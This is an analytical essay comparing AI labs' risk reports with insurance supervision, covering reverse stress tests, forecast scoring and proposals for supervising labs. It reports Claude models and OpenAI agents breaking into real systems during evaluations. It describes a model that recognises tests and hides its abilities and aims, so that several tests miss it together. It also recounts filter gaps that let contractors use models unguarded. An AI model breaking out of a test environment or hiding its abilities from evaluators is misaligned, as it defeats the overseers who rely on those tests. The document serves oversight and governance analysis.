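An office that reviewed labs' frameworks could start by looking for the six faults that insurance supervisors kept finding in insurers' assessments. The table compares these faults with what the labs have published.

| Fault in insurers' assessments | What the labs' documents show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Board approves but doesn't direct | Executives decide and boards oversee; little sign of what directors changed | Unclear |
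| Borrowed template | Frameworks share a structure; risk reports are specific | Mostly avoided |
| Tests that cannot fail | One model failed; elsewhere some tests stopped registering gains and a threshold moved | Mixed |
| Divergent materiality judgements | One lab overlooked a whole route to its models; nobody can compare the others | Partly present |
| Unchecked forecasts | Corrections after incidents, no routine scoring | Present |
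| Untested reliance on outside support | Weak screening by vendors and a partner's faulty tests at one lab | Present at one lab, others unknown |

Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic because it publishes the most. A lab that publishes less will appear to have fewer faults, so readers can't use the table to rank the labs.

### How the labs compare on each fault

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an example of its directors changing an assessment. There is some evidence of disagreement below board level. Claude wrote in its review of the August risk report that the decision to raise the risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This admitted disagreement is more informative than the 93 identical answers from the Isle of Man, but it doesn't show what the board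 did.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) suggest a better measure, the number of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. They consider it more informative than the number of times anyone stopped a project, since frequent stops can result from either alert supervisors or poor controls earlier on. A lab could publish this number without revealing anything about its models' abilities.

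Templates are a smaller problem. The labs' frameworks have similar structures, but Anthropic's August report describes particular failures at Anthropic, so no competitor could issue it as its own. Templates could become a bigger problem if labs begin writing to fit the list of subjects in the American laws.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment results, so at least one lab runs tests that a model can fail. But a test loses value once every new model scores near the maximum, because it can no longer show how much more dangerous the latest one is. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register gains in ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

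A lab can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give significant help but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is vague, but an insurer can't redefine its SCR in the year it might breach it. A lab that changes a threshold should publish its next result under both wordings.

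Materiality is harder to compare. EIOPA could observe that insurers with similar exposures reached different conclusions, but labs set their own thresholds and test different models. Anthropic provides an example of the more dangerous mistake, which is to dismiss a risk before analysing it. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic published its February risk report during this period. It has since acknowledged that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has changed its rating of the February risk from very low to low.

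Anthropic disclosed the gap partly to prompt other developers to look for the same one. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The others may have no such gap, may not have looked for one, or may have found one and not disclosed it. A regulator could find out through a thematic review that asks every lab just one question, which is what routes to its models aren't covered by its safeguards.

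The corrected February rating is a kind of back-test, and so is OpenAI's account of how long it took to stop a model that had reached the internet. But both companies looked back because something had gone wrong. No lab appears to publish regular comparisons of its dated forecasts with what happened.

Irish insurers assumed that a parent company would rescue them, and labs depend on outsiders too. Anthropic relied on vendors to vet the contractors, and many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone who wanted to make a weapon. In a separate case, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use unreleased models. For about two weeks, they could use one of these models, Mythos Preview, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed it off within 90 minutes.

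Anthropic also relied on a partner to build safe tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, all four built by the same partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of these cases. Staff came across the transcripts containing the fourth while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The outside review helped before METR had read anything, because staff had to gather evidence for it.

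### A reverse stress test for a lab

A lab can run a reverse stress test by assuming that its risk report wrongly rated a risk as low, then working back to the errors that could have produced that rating.

Take an invented lab whose report covers the risk that its models help someone make a biological weapon. The lab expects 200 serious attempts a year to get such help. Its filter misses 1% of them, and its monitoring fails to notice 10% of those that get past the filter. The expected number of attempts that succeed unnoticed is therefore

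200 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.2 a year

The lab calls the risk low if this number is below 1. To test the rating, its staff calculate how large each possible error would have to be for the true number to be 1.

| Possible error | The lab's assumption | Value that overturns the rating |
|---|---|---|
| More people try | 200 attempts a year | 1,000 attempts |
| The filter is weaker | Misses 1% | Misses 5% |
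| The monitoring is weaker | Misses 10% | Misses 50% |
| Some attempts bypass both | None | 1 attempt in 250 |

The last row adds the two routes together. If 1 attempt in 250 meets neither safeguard, 0.8 attempts a year succeed that way, and about 0.2 of the remaining attempts succeed each year.

An ordinary stress test would probably vary the first three numbers, because they are in the lab's calculation. The calculation omits the bypass, even though a smaller change there than in any of the three numbers would overturn the rating. The bypass may also be the most likely error, since people who want forbidden help will look for the least protected route.

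Anthropic's gap was of this kind. A flag intended only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so two safeguards that looked separate failed together. Anthropic had one of its models search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did no harm, but Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely that other, similar problems existed.

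The hypothetical lab could act on its result with little effort by testing each route to its models every week. It would send a request that the filter should block, then check that the filter blocked it and the log recorded it. If a request gets through, the rating should lapse until staff have found out why. A test like this on Anthropic's contractor platforms in May 2025 could have exposed the gap at the start.

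The method also works on arguments without numbers. Anthropic bases its August assessment of misalignment on eight main claims, including that its models probably can't do much covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considered. A reviewer using the method would assume the rating is wrong and look for a single error that undermines several claims at once.

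A model that recognises tests could make several of them fail together, by hiding its abilities in one and its aims in another. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a harmful tendency. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 1 in 1,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises all three and behaves well throughout, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, or 50 times as high. Treating the tests as independent would be the same mistake insurers make when they assume too low a correlation between their risks.

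Anthropic includes this possibility in its limitations section. A reverse stress test would also estimate how often a model would have to recognise tests for the "low" rating to be wrong.

### Scoring a register of forecasts

To check its smaller predictions, a lab can keep a register of forecasts, each with a date and a probability. The Brier score measures how good they were:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

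The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table shows one year's forecasts by an invented lab and its invented outside reviewer.

| Event | Lab | Reviewer | Happened? | Lab's score | Reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes half of a set of 40-hour software tasks by June | 60% | 70% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.09 |
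| A model reaches the lab's biology threshold by December | 20% | 40% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Outsiders find a general way around the filters within 30 days of a release | 30% | 60% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Agents complete half of the lab's day-long research tasks unaided by December | 40% | 60% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| A serious alert stays unresolved for over an hour | 10% | 20% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
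| A contractor gains access to an unreleased model | 10% | 20% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.28** | **0.14** |

The lab would have scored better by answering 50% every time. Its probabilities add up to 1.7 events, but four happened, and all four made its models more dangerous or its safeguards weaker than it had expected. Its forecasts were therefore too reassuring, unlike the Irish insurers' projections, which erred towards caution.

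With only six forecasts, four or more of the events would have happened about 4% of the time even if the lab's probabilities had been right and the events unrelated. The events are related, though, because one unexpectedly capable model could cause several of them. A single bad year therefore proves little, but a lab that underestimates its models for three years running should change how it sets its thresholds.

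A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by being honest. If the lab believes that an event has a 20% chance, it can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so and about 0.18 by claiming 5%. The lab could still improve its average by filling the register with easy questions, so the reviewer should choose some of the questions and answer every question in the register. Readers can then compare the two scores on the same list.

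Somebody must also fix each forecast's wording in advance. Because Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026, a forecast that its models would "cross the threshold" by December could have referred to any of three versions. The July version, which Cotra sets out, is a poor subject for a forecast because it also counts progress that Anthropic only expects, so the lab would partly be predicting its own opinion. An outside measurement would be better, such as whether METR's next estimate of the speed-up is above 2.

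The score doesn't show whether a lab's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is right. In a year without one, a lab that put the chance at 0.1% and a lab that put it at 2% both score close to zero, and the lab with the lower estimate scores slightly better, even if that estimate was too low. The register tests a lab's judgement on related questions, and a lab that does badly on those deserves less trust when it estimates the chance of a catastrophe.

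### Where the comparison with insurance breaks down

An insurer can use the same euro of capital to pay for a flood or to cover a fall in share prices, so it can add up different risks and compare the total with a single figure for capital. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that AI governance can borrow the buffers, stress tests and coordinated responses that financial regulators developed after 2008, provided someone explicitly translates them. Buffers are the hardest to translate. A lab can strengthen its safeguards well before a model reaches a threshold, which gives it time to react if the model turns out to be more capable than expected. But those extra safeguards don't compensate anyone after a pandemic the way an insurer's capital pays policyholders after a storm.

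Labs have no common unit for measuring their risks, so solvency targets and capital add-ons have no real equivalent for them. Labs can still use reverse stress tests, which need only a quantity that can turn out worse than assumed, such as the number of attempts that get past a filter. But a lab has to run a separate test for each risk, and it can't add the results together.

Insurers also have long records of fires, storms and deaths, whereas labs have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often one might occur. Near misses are a partial substitute. They can show how quickly a lab notices trouble, but they are much weaker evidence of how bad the worst case would be. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, before the break-in at Hugging Face, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit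 in July. A lab could record this delay for every incident and see whether it shrinks.

A supervisor with 100 similar insurers can look for outliers. This works less well with four labs, because the one that disagrees with the others may be the only one that is right. But with so few labs to cover, a reviewer who finds a fault at one can ask each of the others about it.

Because there are few labs, they may also share weaknesses. In an interview with the podcaster Aaron, Nathan Barnard draws on central banks' stress tests, which examine whether one bank's failure would bring down others. For labs, the equivalent would be to examine what would happen if an evaluation company or data vendor that several of them use made a serious mistake.

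The yearly ORSA cycle is too slow for labs. Anthropic's August report was published a month after its cut-off date, a delay that Mowshowitz says would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. METR's review of the research section appeared 113 days after the cut-off, and by then METR had evaluated a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish two durations for each generation of models: how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review. They use the term "review debt" for questions about one generation that are still unanswered when the lab trains or releases the next. If this debt keeps growing, the lab is making decisions about new models without having understood earlier ones. A review doesn't have to be faster than training, though, and a quick one may be poor.

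EIOPA's rule that an insurer should carry out a new ORSA when its risks change suits labs much better than a fixed date. Suitable triggers would include a large training run, giving a new group of people access to a model, and a failed test of a safeguard. Insurers took years to correct even the easier faults. Labs write several reports a year, so they have more chances to learn, but they also have less time to notice each mistake before a more capable model arrives.

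Publicity also changes the incentives. Unlike an American insurer, a lab that admits a weakness in its report has to worry about how customers, competitors and newspapers will react. Anthropic's disclosure of its filter gap led to a headline about bioweapons, which a rival would have avoided by never looking for such a gap. The lesson from insurance that punishment discourages candour therefore applies more strongly to labs.

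A lab's public report also leaves out some of the best evidence. In its review, Claude objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment, and argued that the company could have published an abstracted version. Much of the evidence in METR's study of research acceleration was also redacted. An insurer's supervisor avoids this problem by reading the full report.

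### Could a supervisor for labs work?

The remaining difference is that labs' outside reviewers, unlike insurance supervisors, can't order a firm to correct its assessment. Several authors want to close this gap by borrowing from financial supervision, mostly of banks. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as the power to gather unpublished information and the discretion to decide when to act on it. Wills proposes a law that would forbid developers to train models above a certain size unless they accepted supervision. The supervisor could begin by reading regular reports and spreading good practice. If it later found serious risks, it could delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

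Anthropic pointed to bank supervision when it announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company. The evaluators would have the right to publish, but Rosenbacke and colleagues object that the plan leaves out three things that make bank supervision work: the bank doesn't control the supervisor's pay, the supervisor has a known series of steps from a question to an order, and the supervisor has the power to enforce that order.

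Critics can point to the supervisors' own record. After three large American banks failed in 2023, Tarullo (2026) writes, virtually everyone, including the banking agencies, gave bank supervision a considerable share of the blame. He adds that similar shortcomings might be widespread. Switzerland's supervisor raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed.

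These failures show that access and legal powers are not enough, though not that banks would have been safer without supervisors, because nobody hears about the failures that supervisors prevented. In the insurance reviews, too, some faults persisted for years after supervisors had described them. A supervisor for labs should therefore announce in advance the consequences of each serious finding. For example, a lab that can't show within 30 days that its filters cover a route to its models would have to close that route.

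Part of the criticism remains. When a bank fails, the state can protect depositors and sell the business to another bank within days, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous pathogen that quickly. It may be tolerable for bank supervisors to miss a few failures in a decade, but missing as many in AI could be disastrous. Supervision can therefore add to a lab's own safeguards, but it can't justify weakening them.

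The blog post *Experts Everywhere* (2026) attacks Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two Wharton professors who recommended bank-style supervision in the Wall Street Journal. It raises a different objection, that AI software is too important to national security to share with a government that suffers Chinese espionage and leaks by its own employees. Wills also accepts that supervisors with access to a lab's secrets would attract hackers. This is a good reason to limit what information leaves the lab. But to check whether a filter ran on every platform, a supervisor needs logs and test results, not the model's weights. METR already works inside Anthropic, and a supervisor can likewise read these records on the lab's premises.

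Wills is also concerned that supervisors will become too deferential, especially when the companies they oversee pay far higher salaries. To address this, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American securities firms under a government agency. The new body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would be unlikely to allow for a civil servant. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three seats. A charge on computing providers would fund the body, so no single lab could threaten its budget.

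Google and the head of Google DeepMind have called for such a body, and Thomas cites a Bloomberg report from July 2026 that the US Treasury secretary had helped develop a similar plan.

Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, considers a body like FINRA unconstitutional because its staff examine firms and enforce the law without having been properly appointed as public officers. Thomas tries to meet a related objection by having a government agency approve every rule and hear appeals. This may not satisfy Morgan, who objects both to who does the work and to who approves it. American courts would have to settle the question. The objection doesn't apply to a public office such as New York's DIGIT, so a public supervisor would be legally safer, though harder to staff.

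Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a comparison with cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants regulation modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, with required technical testing of models. This approach has an advantage over the ORSA because it tests the models directly. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* explains that financial supervisors mainly judge whether a firm has a good process for managing risk, not how large the risk is. Irish insurers developed sound processes years before they ran sound stress tests, and a lab could likewise have an excellent process and a dangerous model.

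A test of the model alone would have missed Anthropic's filter gap. The classifiers could have passed every test before release, because the fault lay in how the company had connected them to one of its platforms. Tests before release also come too late for a model that a lab uses internally for months. Labs need both tests of the model and reviews of how the company reached its conclusion and what it left out. The insurance experience is useful mainly for these reviews.
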